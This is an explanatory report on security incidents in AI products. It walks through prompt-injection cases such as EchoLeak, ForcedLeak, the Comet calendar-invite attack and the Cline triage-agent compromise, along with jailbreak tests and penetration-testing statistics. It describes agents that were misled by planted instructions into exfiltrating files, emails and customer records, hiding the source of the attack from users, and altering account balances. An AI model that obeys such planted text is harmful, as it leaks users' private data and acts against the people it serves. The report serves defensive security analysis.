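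CodeWall claims that a changed prompt leaves no trace in the logs. Kiledjian considers this too absolute, because a company that logs database changes or keeps earlier versions of its prompts might notice the change. The risk still justifies treating prompts as carefully as program code. D'Angelo similarly argues that if retrieval and access rules are stored in an ordinary database, anyone who can write to it can change the assistant's behaviour without changing the model.

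A jailbreak test of Lilli would have measured how the assistant responded under the system prompt in use that day. An hour later, someone with write access could have replaced that prompt with one that had no instructions to refuse. McKinsey could then no longer have used a good test result to judge how the assistant was behaving, even though the model was the same.

Other kinds of testing also seem to have failed. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers had missed the flaw for more than two years, and that ZAP, a widely used free scanner, didn't find it when CodeWall ran it. Price has a commercial interest in saying this, since CodeWall sells an alternative, but there is a technical reason to believe the claim about scanners. The flaw was in how Lilli handled the names of data fields, and Kiledjian notes that most testing tools concentrate on the values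 inside them.

### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for R1, a model that performed about as well as leading American ones and reportedly cost far less to train. Two security companies examined DeepSeek that month and published their results two days apart. Wiz, a cloud security company, looked at DeepSeek's internet-facing systems. Cisco, working with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to jailbreak R1.

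Cisco randomly chose 50 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and used software to search for a jailbreak for each. The software found one every time, an attack success rate of 100 per cent. People checked the results, and the whole test cost less than $50.

Wiz began by listing about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses, most of which looked harmless. Within minutes it found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password and take full control of. The database contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for other systems. Wiz says it looked only far enough to establish what was there.

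| | Cisco's test | Wiz's examination |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The R1 model | DeepSeek's servers |
| Method | Automated jailbreaks of 50 harmful requests | A search for exposed systems |
| Result | A jailbreak for every request | An open database of chats and keys |
| Who was at risk | Anyone a user of R1 might harm | DeepSeek and the people using its service |
| What happened next | DeepSeek's later models remained easy to jailbreak | DeepSeek closed the database in under an hour |

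R1 is an open-weight model, so a company running its own copy would inherit the weaknesses Cisco found but would have no connection to DeepSeek's database. Someone who asked DeepSeek's own chatbot private questions was at greater risk from the database, and might never have tried to jailbreak anything.

Cisco's result is not a reliable basis for predicting one like Wiz's, although a company careless about refusals could also be careless about databases. In the same Cisco test, Meta's Llama 3.1 had an attack success rate of 96 per cent, according to Futurism, while Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 per cent for OpenAI's o1. These figures are not grounds for concluding that Meta had probably left a database open, or that OpenAI had probably not.

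The exposed database was also much easier to fix than the jailbreaks. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, said in a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post that DeepSeek took the data down in less than an hour. DeepSeek only had to close off one database. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, low-skill attackers still succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time, and a public jailbreak written for the previous model worked without changes.

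The exposure was fixed quickly, but it may already have caused harm. Luttwak thought Wiz was probably not the only one to have found the database, because finding it was so simple. That is a guess, but the open database put DeepSeek's users at risk whether or not anyone could jailbreak R1.

Each company found the kind of problem that its products address. Cisco concluded that businesses need third-party guardrails and mentioned its own product, AI Defense. Wiz concluded that the immediate risks to AI applications come from the infrastructure around them. Both findings seem sound, but neither company examined the other's subject, and Cisco still called its test of the model a "security assessment". Cisco has since become more cautious. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) warn that a success rate from single prompts may be an insufficient basis for security decisions.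 They suggest adding longer conversations, but those would not have uncovered the database either.

### How such cases become public

In October 2026, TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* reported that a researcher could reach 13 million conversations with Energize Lab's robots. The same month, Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* reported that the AI service 302.ai had left 17.6 million files in open storage, including more than 144,000 chat logs. Nobody confirmed any malicious access. Another AI toy maker, Miko, left thousands of its toys' replies to children in a public dataset, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*.

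A model that resists manipulation does not necessarily protect everything behind it. One case is enough to show this, and McHire is the clearest because the researchers tried to manipulate the bot and failed. But even a long list of cases would not be enough to estimate how often AI products have such flaws.

Researchers choose their targets for particular reasons. Wiz examined DeepSeek because the company was in the news. Price asked an AI model to suggest well-known organisations that published rules for reporting flaws, and it picked McKinsey. Thacker looked at Bondu because of a neighbour's question. Few outsiders would have a reason to check a little-known company's AI assistant, which might be better or worse protected than any of these.

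Publication filters the results further. In March 2026, CodeWall followed its McKinsey post with others about successful attacks, including those on the Boston Consulting Group and an AI recruiting company. A security vendor has little to gain from describing the systems its agent failed to enter. Companies seldom publish what their own testers find, though Microsoft has described finding server-side request forgery, another conventional web flaw, in an AI product. Criminals who copy a database have no reason to announce how they got in. This may be why researchers are the only outsiders known to have seen the data at McHire, Bondu and Lilli.

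Lists of AI incidents inherit these biases. The OECD's monitor gathers cases automatically from the news, and its entry on Bondu, *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw*, consists largely of AI-generated text. The AI Incident Database's entry on Lilli, *Incident 1412*, relies on a single report by CodeWall. A machine classifier recorded "AI" as the main cause of that incident, although access came through an endpoint that required no login. Counting entries in such lists would measure press coverage and how the classifier labels incidents as much as the security of AI products.

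These cases also cannot show that ordinary flaws cause more breaches than prompt injection does, because they are all cases in which nobody needed to manipulate a model. To estimate either rate, testers would have to choose a sample of AI products before knowing anything about their security, test them all the same way, and publish all the results, including those for products in which they found nothing.

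## Disclosed flaws involving retrieved content, permissions and agent actions

The researchers who got into McHire, Lilli and DeepSeek's database bypassed the model. Others have manipulated the model itself by leaving instructions in an email, a web form, a calendar invitation or a software bug report for someone else's AI agent to read. The harm each attack could do depended on what the application let the agent access. One chatbot was so badly set up that a tester did not need to mislead it.

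### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three features that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker can get in front of the model
- a way to communicate externally that could carry data out

If an AI agent can access private data, read content written by outsiders and send messages, an outsider can plant instructions that make it collect private data and send it out. An insurer's assistant has all three abilities if it opens claim files, reads repair estimates written by outsiders and sends email. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists 17 cases of this kind from April 2023 to June 2025, in products that include ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat.

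Removing any one feature limits the damage, even though the model still follows hidden instructions just as readily. If the insurer's assistant could not open claim files, an instruction hidden in an estimate could extract little more than the public policy wording. If the assistant never read outside documents, the outsider would have nowhere to put the instruction. If the email tool sent only to the customer's registered address, the claim file would reach nobody else.

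The first two changes would make the assistant much less useful, because customers want it to read their claims and documents. Restricting where data can go usually limits the assistant less. This may explain Willison's observation that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the routes through which data can leave. But it is hard to find every route. Any tool that can make a web request can send data out, even if it only loads an image or offers the user a link to click.

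Vendors also sell filters that try to recognise malicious instructions. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of them, and says that catching 95 per cent of attacks would be a failing grade in web security. An attacker can reword an instruction until it gets past the filter, but a rule that limits the email tool to one address applies however the instruction is worded.

The trifecta describes data theft, so an agent that avoids it by having no way to send data out could still delete a file or approve a payment. But the trifecta helps explain why a jailbreak-only report misses the problem. Willison says that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking often ignore prompt injection, because they don't think an embarrassing reply from someone else's model is their concern.

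### Images that carried data out

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files, internal websites and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that when the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, it might retrieve the outsider's email along with genuine documents. The model could then follow the email's instructions and put confidential information into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it would send that information to the attacker. Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, though they had to use Copilot.

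Four safeguards failed. A classifier meant to detect injected instructions did not flag the email. A filter that removes links to outside websites missed some link formats. The page's content security policy limited the sites from which a browser could load material, but one permitted Microsoft service would forward requests to other sites. Copilot normally cites its sources, but instructions in the email could stop it from citing that email.

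Only employees could use Copilot, and the login worked correctly. The attacker didn't need an account because the email put their text into the model's input. In Ravia's view, the underlying fault was that text from outside the company could direct what the model did with internal data.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and NIST gave it 7.5, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Both judged the attack easy and the possible loss of confidential data severe. Microsoft, unlike NIST, also judged that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data. The scores therefore differ partly because Microsoft and NIST disagreed about whether the attack crossed a trust boundary.

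Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers had been affected. A later case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), also reports no exploitation outside research, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded none in June 2025.

Ravia recommends filters that run while the application is in use, including Aim's own. He argues that defenders can build better filters by defining attacks more precisely, as programmers did for particular kinds of memory error. He may be right, but EchoLeak got past a classifier that Microsoft had built to block such attacks, which is a reason not to rely on a filter alone.

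#### The expired domain in ForcedLeak

Salesforce's Agentforce is a platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. Many companies also use Web-to-Lead, a public form where potential customers leave their details. According to The Hacker News (2025), Noma Security reported a flaw called ForcedLeak on 28 July 2025 that affected companies using Agentforce and Web-to-Lead together.

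An attacker could put instructions in an enquiry form, and Agentforce would read them when an employee asked about that enquiry. The agent could then send out other people's contact details in a request for an image. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison (2025) calls this flaw a classic example of the lethal trifecta.

Salesforce, like Microsoft, limited which sites the page could load images from. But one domain on its list had expired, so anyone could buy it. Salesforce Ben quotes Noma as saying that Salesforce has secured the domain again and now enforces a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce.

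Both attacks therefore depended on a badly maintained list of trusted sites as well as on the model. A tester could have found the expired domain without prompting the model, by checking who owned each address on the list.

Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Noma's severity score for ForcedLeak rose from 9.1 to 9.4. According to Rankiteo (2025), which summarises an article in The Register, this score uses a newer version of CVSS than EchoLeak's, so the 0.1-point difference between the two flaws means little. Rankiteo also says that Salesforce found no evidence of abuse. Noma sells security for AI agents and had recently raised $100 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. It therefore gains from publicity about such flaws, but Salesforce's repairs support the main facts.

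### Public forms and email tools

Agentforce had a similar problem in April 2026. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that an attacker could again put instructions in a public lead form and get customer records back, this time by email. The earlier fix had restricted web addresses, which doesn't stop an agent from sending data by email.

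Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described", according to Claw Times (2026), and it made human confirmation the default for emails that agents send. The model may still follow the instruction, but an employee can notice that the agent is about to send customer records to a stranger. Confirmation protects the data only if employees read the emails before they approve them.

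The firm Capsule Security disclosed this flaw together with one in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building agents. The Copilot Studio flaw let an attacker use a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, to make an agent email customer data to an outside address. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) gives it a CVSS score of 7.5 and lists it as not exploited. Microsoft rated it Critical on its own scale.

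Capsule reported the flaw in November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. Security Boulevard describes the flaw as fixed and STAR Labs lists an official fix, but Claw Times says the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving. A company that runs such an agent would need to test its own forms and email actions to be sure the patch works.

### A browser agent that opened local files

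Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an agent that can read pages and act for the user. Zenity (2026) disclosed in March that an attacker could take control of the agent with a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent also opened files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attacker. It then gave the user the reply they expected.

Unlike an ordinary browser, Comet could read through a user's files because of text on a web page, and it did not ask the user for approval first. Zenity says Comet displayed internal safety warnings during the attack, but only after the data had left, much like the late refusals in *Mind the GAP*.

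A second version of the attack targeted the password manager 1Password. If the user had let the agent use 1Password, an attacker could steal stored passwords or take over the account without exploiting any flaw in 1Password's software. 1Password said the root cause was in Perplexity's browser. That explanation fits the facts, since the agent was using access the user had granted, though it also serves 1Password's interests.

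*PerplexedBrowser* (Khushal, 2026) reposts a timeline from Zenity. The researchers reported the file attack on 22 October 2025, and a month later Bugcrowd, a company that manages bug bounties, rated it P1, its highest priority. Perplexity issued a fix in January 2026. TechRepublic's *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files* (2026) reports that the researchers bypassed this fix with a small variation of the attack, and a second fix in February restricted the agent's access to local files.

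The February fix removed one part of the trifecta, access to private data, by blocking the route to the files that Zenity had demonstrated. A calendar invitation might still mislead the agent. The Decoder adds that some of the fixes from Perplexity and 1Password were opt-in, so users who kept the default settings remained exposed.

Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, called the problem "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems" and said it was not a bug. He may be right about the model's tendency to follow instructions it reads, but the access to local files was a design decision, and Perplexity changed it. Zenity sells protection for AI agents, and its reports describe demonstrations rather than attacks on real victims.

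### A coding project's triage agent

Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, is the only product in this section that an outsider is known to have exploited. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up an agent to sort the issues (problem reports) that people file on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the agent could run commands on the machine it was using. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that this was equivalent to letting every GitHub user run commands on that machine.

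The agent had permission to read the project's code and write to issues, but not to change the code. However, GitHub let the sorting job share temporary storage with the job that published a new test version of Cline every night. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could tamper with that storage, get into the publishing job and steal its publishing credentials. Adnan Khan (2026) points out in *Clinejection* that the credentials for test versions could also publish the versions that ordinary users install.

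The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the model that best resisted injections in the public competition. Khan says the agent followed his instructions in every test he ran on a copy of the project, but he doesn't say how many tests he ran. The instructions resembled a normal step in software development, which may be why the model didn't treat them as an attack. A low attack success rate in other scenarios would not have reliably predicted the model's behavior in this one.

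Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. It also tried to revoke the exposed credentials, but deleted the wrong one. The next day, Khan passed on an anonymous message from someone who claimed to have working credentials, and Cline assured him that it had revoked them all.

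On 17 February, someone used the remaining credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate but unrelated AI agent, on users' computers. It was available for about eight hours, and users downloaded it around 4,000 times, according to PointGuard AI's *Cline CLI Supply Chain Attack Installs OpenClaw* (2026). Cline found no other changes in the release, and found nothing unauthorised when it compared its other releases with the source code.

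Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue showing that somebody attacked the project on 28 January. This was 12 days before Khan's article appeared, so the attacker had not learned the method from it. The attacker had apparently found Khan's test copy of the project, which was public at the time. Bargury thinks this was probably a bug bounty hunter demonstrating the flaw, because the same account had tested a New Relic project set up for that purpose. If the credential was stolen on 28 January, the attacker had it for almost three weeks before using it.

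Cline's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the incident "low" and gives no numeric score. Bargury objects that a breach of this kind is as serious as any. Cline's rating reflects the altered version's effect on the people who installed it, which was small, while Bargury's reflects what the attacker could have published instead. Cline had celebrated five million installations, and the attacker may also have been able to publish Cline's code editor extension until 9 February. A buyer judging the design should give more weight to Bargury's rating, because the harm was small because of what the attacker chose to publish, not because of Cline's safeguards.

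Cline has not restored the agent, and says that any successor will be read-only and unable to run commands. It stopped using shared storage in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived credentials for the command-line tool with a method that ties each release to a particular version of the code. It also now tests whether revoked credentials have stopped working.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers showed that a single malicious GitHub issue could compromise automated jobs that used coding agents from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. All three companies released mitigations, but eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) warns that organisations with similar default settings may still be at risk.

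### A chatbot that ran any query

Sometimes an attacker does not need to hide instructions anywhere. *Dumping a Database with an AI Chatbot* (Pandya, 2024) describes a paid test of an unnamed organisation's systems for the security company Synack. The Cloud Security Alliance republished the account.

Pandya found a login page, typed "admin" as the username and got in. Any other username worked too, so the page had no real authentication. The login led to a chatbot, and when Pandya asked what it could do, it replied that it could look up employee data and run database queries.

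Pandya then asked how many departments the organisation had, and the chatbot ran a query and answered 73. It also ran queries that Pandya had written. Because it connected to the database through the default administrator account, it could read a table of people's records and list and read files on the server. Pandya took ten rows from the table as evidence and reported the flaw, and Synack paid a reward.

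The chatbot worked as its developers had intended, and no part of the conversation was a jailbreak. The organisation needed a working login, but even with one, any employee who signed in could have read everyone's records, because the database account had far more access than a question about departments requires. If the account had been limited to a few harmless tables, the same requests would have failed even if the chatbot passed them on.

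### What a model-level test could have found

| Case | Untrusted text | Data or tools in reach | Missing check | Severity | Fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email from an outsider | Email, files and chats | Outside text could direct the use of internal data | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NIST) | Patch in May 2025 | None |
| ForcedLeak, 2025 | Public web form | Customer records | Nobody had renewed a trusted domain | 9.4 | Domain secured, trusted addresses enforced | None |
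| Agentforce, 2026 | Public web form | Customer records, email | No approval by default before sending | Not stated | Human confirmation by default | Not stated |
| Copilot Studio, 2026 | SharePoint form | Customer data, email | Form text could trigger email | 7.5 | Patch in January 2026, possibly incomplete | None |
| Comet, 2026 | Calendar invitation | Local files, password manager | No approval before opening files | P1 (Bugcrowd) | File access restricted in February 2026 | None reported |
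| Cline, 2026 | GitHub issue | Commands, then publishing credentials | Sorting and publishing jobs shared storage | Low (Cline) | Agent removed, credential revoked | Yes, an altered release |
| Pandya's chatbot, 2024 | None | Employee database, server files | No real login, administrator access to the database | Not stated | Not stated | Only by the tester |

A model-level test could have given some sign of the first six flaws. A tester could have put an email or form entry containing an instruction into the model's input and seen from the reply that the model followed it. But that is a test for prompt injection, which a jailbreak-only report would probably leave out.

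The flaw in Pandya's chatbot would have been even easier to miss. A tester who asked what the chatbot could do would have learned that it could run database queries, which is a strong hint of the flaw. But a judge looking for harmful text would have found nothing wrong with that reply or with the number 73.

Even a tester who noticed these hints could not have worked out the consequences from the model's text. Before Salesforce introduced human confirmation, an Agentforce agent that obeyed the form entry would have sent customer records to the attacker. Afterwards, the same tool call would only leave a strange email waiting for an employee's approval. Similarly, a misled Comet could leak local files until Perplexity blocked that route by restricting Comet's access to them.

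The reply also can't show whether a domain has expired or which account a chatbot uses to reach a database. To find out how serious Cline's flaw was, Khan had to read the project's configuration files, learn that the two jobs shared storage, and check what the nightly credentials could publish.

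## What professional testers report finding in AI applications

Adnan Khan could read Cline's configuration files because the project is open source. Most companies keep such files private, so usually only testers working for the owner can read them. Microsoft has had a team of such testers since 2018. Its January 2025 paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, draws on more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, including both bare models and complete applications.

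### Microsoft's scheme for describing an attack

Microsoft's testers describe each attack by its system, actor, technique, weakness and impact. The system is whatever they are testing. The actor is the person they imitate, who may be a criminal or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. The technique is the method, the weakness is the flaw that lets it work, and the impact is the harm that follows. The paper's examples include these three, the first of which is hypothetical:

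| System | Actor | Technique | Weakness | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that summarises email | Scammer | Instruction hidden in an email | Model confuses data with instructions | User clicks a malicious link and loses data |
| Model connected to speech software | Scammer | Jailbreak | Too little safety training | Someone loses money or has their identity stolen |
| Video-processing application | Malicious user | Crafted video file | Outdated video software | User reaches internal systems |

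In the second example, the jailbreak got the model to accept the aim of a scam, but the harm would be the victim's lost money. Microsoft also counts harmful content as an impact, so a jailbreak can have an impact without any tools.

The team recommends choosing the impact first, then working back to how an attacker could cause it, so that the findings are more likely to matter in practice. Which impact to choose depends on what the system can do and where people use it. The same model could help a novelist or summarise patients' records, and a failure would be far more serious with the records. At the insurer, testers might start with a stranger obtaining a claim file, then list the ways this could happen, including a changed claim number, a planted repair estimate and an email tool that accepts any address. Testers who started with a library of jailbreaks would have no reason to try changing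 the claim number.

Microsoft's team warns that strategies aimed only at models "may not translate into vulnerabilities in production systems", because the surrounding software differs between products. It adds that testers who ignore ordinary components, such as filters and databases, will probably miss important flaws. In one operation, the team injected text that made an application write a script, then ran the script to extract users' private data. The attack depended on both the model and what the application allowed generated code to do.

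The video application had a security flaw outside the model. It used an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video, that allowed server-side request forgery, in which an outsider makes a server send requests on their behalf, including to internal systems they cannot reach directly. Someone could have uploaded a crafted video and gained access to internal resources. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access, so that a similar flaw in future would do less damage.

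The paper also describes outside research which found that an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot using the lengths of the tokens sent over the network. Training the model to refuse more requests would not have helped, because the leak was in how the service transmitted its replies.

Microsoft reports what share of each year's operations looked for security flaws or for harmful content, but not how many flaws of each type the team found. It chose the paper's five case studies to illustrate its lessons, so they don't show how common each type is. Four concern harmful or biased output, and only the video application involves a conventional security flaw. Microsoft was also writing about its own products, so it had reason to leave out embarrassing cases.

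### Figures from penetration-testing firms

Security firms publish more numbers. All the figures below come from the firms' own clients, and all the firms sell the tests they describe.

The research firm Cyentia Institute produced the *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) with Cobalt, which has the largest dataset. The report covers more than 16,500 penetration tests of all kinds. Testers rated 32 per cent of their findings in AI products as high risk, compared with 12 per cent of findings overall. CyberCX (2026), a security company that is part of Accenture, found at least one severe flaw in half of its tests of AI applications. BreachLock's *Penetration Testing Intelligence Report* (2026) includes AI tests for the first time and rates 12.7 per cent of their findings as critical or high.

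| Firm | Whole sample | Serious flaws in AI tests | The firm's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt, analysed by Cyentia Institute | Over 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations in five years | 32% of findings | 12% of findings in all tests |
| CyberCX | Over 7,500 engagements for more than 1,400 customers in three years | Half of tests had at least one | Almost double the rate for web applications |
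| BreachLock | 4,970 tests in 12 months | 12.7% of findings | Higher than for any other type of test |

CyberCX reports the share of tests that found a severe flaw, while Cobalt and BreachLock report the share of findings that were severe. If a test turns up ten flaws and one is severe, CyberCX counts the whole test as having a severe flaw, but only 10 per cent of the findings are severe. Cobalt's and BreachLock's figures still differ widely. The two firms may rate severity differently, and a firm that records more minor problems will report a smaller severe share. BreachLock averages 107 findings per test across all its work, which suggests that it records many minor problems.

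All three firms found more serious flaws in AI products than in their other work. Their agreement is stronger evidence than any single percentage, though it could partly reflect how severely testers rate unfamiliar flaws. Cobalt argues that its ratio can't be only a novelty effect because it was the same in 2025 and 2026. But the 2025 figure covered tests since 2022, and the 2026 dataset covers five years, so the two figures may share many tests.

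BreachLock also says that every AI application it tested had at least one flaw from OWASP's list of risks for language models. The list is broad and a minor flaw is enough to count, so this is weak evidence of how dangerous the products were. BreachLock's founder acknowledges that "the sample is early".

#### What kinds of flaw they found

According to Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), the most common finding in its AI tests in 2024 was SQL injection, the flaw that CodeWall exploited in McKinsey's Lilli. It accounted for 19.4 per cent of findings, followed by unsafe handling of the model's output at 14.5 per cent and prompt injection at 11.5 per cent. Stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves code on a website and the code then runs in other visitors' browsers, made up 9.7 per cent. SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting are both conventional web flaws,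 and together they made up 29 per cent of what Cobalt found in products that clients had submitted for AI testing.

In Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), prompt injection is now the largest category of findings, at 37.6 per cent, followed by unsafe output handling at 10.2 per cent, disclosure of sensitive information at 6.2 per cent and excessive agency at 4 per cent. Conventional flaws may not have become rarer, however. The categories Cobalt names add up to less than 60 per cent of findings, and it gives no figure for SQL injection. Cobalt's clients, their products or its way of classifying flaws may also have changed.

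Some of these percentages probably rest on very few cases. Cobalt gives a severity figure for each category, apparently the share of findings in that category rated serious. If so, the published percentages fit a total of about 400 findings. Cobalt calls the 50 per cent severity for insecure plugins and model theft "catastrophic", but it could then mean one serious finding out of two.

A chart in BreachLock's report shows prompt injection as 28 per cent of findings, while the press release from BreachLock (2026) says that 28 per cent of tested applications had the flaw. The chart is probably right, because its ten categories add up to 100 per cent. All ten come from OWASP's list for language models, so the chart has no category for ordinary flaws such as SQL injection and cannot show how common they were.

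The label "prompt injection" also covers findings with very different consequences. Cobalt's anonymised cases include an AI tutor for students that testers persuaded to discuss human reproduction, and a fraud-detection system that revealed its database structure and fragments of customers' personal data. Cobalt classes both as prompt injection, but the first is much closer to a jailbreak. The fix for the fraud-detection system included limiting the model to the data fields it needed, which would help even if someone manipulated it again.

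Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes weaknesses in several clients' products, drawn from a testing service that completed over 100 assessments in 2025, but gives no rates. A retailer's refund system approved a payment without the usual manual review after testers altered the image of a receipt. In a health-insurance app, testers could insert malicious code into the app's personalised guidance, which might have let an attacker steal health data. At an online pharmacy, they got past a filter and made the assistant give inaccurate information about drugs. Kroll says that prompt injection becomes serious when an attacker can combine it with another weakness. The refund system is an example, since the model's decision could release money with no further check.

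#### How many flaws clients fixed

Cobalt's clients fixed 38 per cent of serious flaws in AI products, up from 21 per cent in the previous year's report but still the lowest rate for any type of test. The rate for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, was 77.3 per cent. The time to fix a serious AI flaw rose from 19 to 36 days, which Cobalt attributes to clients taking on harder problems after fixing the easy ones. That is plausible because the fix time covers only completed repairs, so it can rise when clients start finishing the difficult ones.

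Cobalt blames the low rate partly on companies' dependence on outside model developers, lack of expertise, and pressure to launch quickly. How testers write up a flaw may also matter. A finding that the model follows injected instructions could stay open indefinitely, since nobody has a complete fix. If the tester instead reports that the email tool accepts any recipient, an engineer can close the finding by restricting the addresses.

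Repair rates are even harder to compare between firms than severity. Across all types of test, Cyentia Institute reports a repair rate of 52 per cent, while BreachLock reports 4.3 per cent. A gap that large suggests that the firms record repairs differently.

None of these samples can show how common flaws are in AI products generally, because every client chose to buy a test. Such clients may be more careful than other companies, or they may have ordered tests of the products that worried them most. Some tests also take place before launch, so users never encounter the flaws. The figures show the insurer that SQL injection and overpowered agents occur in real AI products and that its testers should look for both, but they don't give the probability that its own assistant has either.

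### Scope and findings in published audits

Individual audits show more clearly how testers reach their findings. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes a test of the Comet browser's AI features that the security firm carried out for Perplexity in April 2025, before the browser launched.

Trail of Bits began with a threat model, a map of what an attacker might want and how they could get it. The model divided the product into two zones: the user's computer, which held browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools could fetch pages, control the browser and search its history, which created routes for data to move between the zones. The testers then looked for ways to misuse those routes.

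Trail of Bits found four injection techniques, and every attack it built had the same result. When a user asked the assistant to summarise a page that an attacker controlled, the assistant also read the user's Gmail and sent the contents to the attacker. A report that counted successful prompts might list these as four or more findings. In Microsoft's terms, they are several techniques with one impact, and the underlying weakness is that the assistant did not treat outside content as untrusted. Trail of Bits recommends separating outside content from the developer's instructions and giving agents only the permissions they need.

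One attack also shows that a single failed attempt proves little. It worked in a draft with accidental spelling mistakes, but the assistant detected the fraud when the testers corrected them. If they had spelled everything correctly the first time, they might have recorded a successful defence.

Perplexity's security lead said the work helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. But a good audit in April did not guarantee that the product's AI features would be secure later. In October 2025, Zenity reported its calendar-invitation attack on local files. Trail of Bits' published description of the user's computer mentions browser data but not other files. The audit may not have covered that route, or Perplexity may have changed the product afterwards.

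Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) reports four issues in an open-source chatbot that uses RAG. They could let an attacker corrupt the chatbot's answers, cause it to take in documents inaccurately, or possibly make it unavailable. These issues mostly concern the documents the chatbot takes in and the answers it gives, whereas the firm's later Comet findings concern private data leaving through an agent's tools.

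Penetration-testing firms rarely publish clients' reports, but some release samples to attract customers. Abacus Group's *LLM Penetration Testing Sample Report* (2026) is a redacted example. Its scope statement refers to both OWASP's guidelines for testing web applications and OWASP's list of risks for language models. Abacus Group limits the findings to the agreed scope and says the testing is "not exhaustive". A buyer can infer from the scope statement that the work should extend beyond the model, though the statement does not prove that Abacus Group tests well.

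Alpha-Omega, an open-source security initiative, combined the same two kinds of testing when it audited a set of open-source AI projects. Its reviewers looked for conventional and AI-specific flaws by hand, used automated tools, and examined how well each project maintained its code. They did not arrange the audits with the projects beforehand, which avoids relying on clients who volunteer. However, Alpha-Omega does not say which findings belong to which project, so readers cannot connect a flaw to a particular design.

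### Palo Alto Networks' two scans of one agent

Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond Jailbreaks* (2026) compares a generic test of an AI agent with one tailored to that agent. The security company built the agent for internal research. It worked like a banking assistant and could sign users in, check balances, query a database and withdraw money.

The first scan used a standard library of attacks and gave the agent a risk score of 11 out of 100, or "low". None of the attempts to obtain unsafe content succeeded. The second scan first queried the agent about its tools, data and restrictions, then used the answers to design attacks. The score rose to 71, or "high". The agent disclosed the balances and transaction histories of three other users. In another attack, the agent altered the balances of 88 wallets on the fifth attempt and reported moving $440,000.

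The scores are the company's own measure of risk, so the second scan's score of 71 does not mean that it found 71 vulnerabilities. Palo Alto Networks does not explain how it calculates the scores, and a buyer therefore cannot tell what a difference of 60 points means.

The first scan's detailed results were also more informative than its score. The scan extracted the system prompt every time, got the agent to disclose its tools in 51.9 per cent of attempts, and succeeded with about 20 per cent of prompt injections. These results would have given a tester good reason to investigate what the tools could do, but a manager who read only the score of 11 would not have had that reason.

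Palo Alto Networks attributes the higher score to knowledge of the system and persistent attempts that adapted to the agent's replies. Because the second scan had both advantages, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Jailbreaks can still be useful, since the attack that altered the wallets was a role-play jailbreak. The difference was that it targeted a tool with access to other people's accounts. The testers then used logs to confirm that the agent had changed the balances and not just made up the story.

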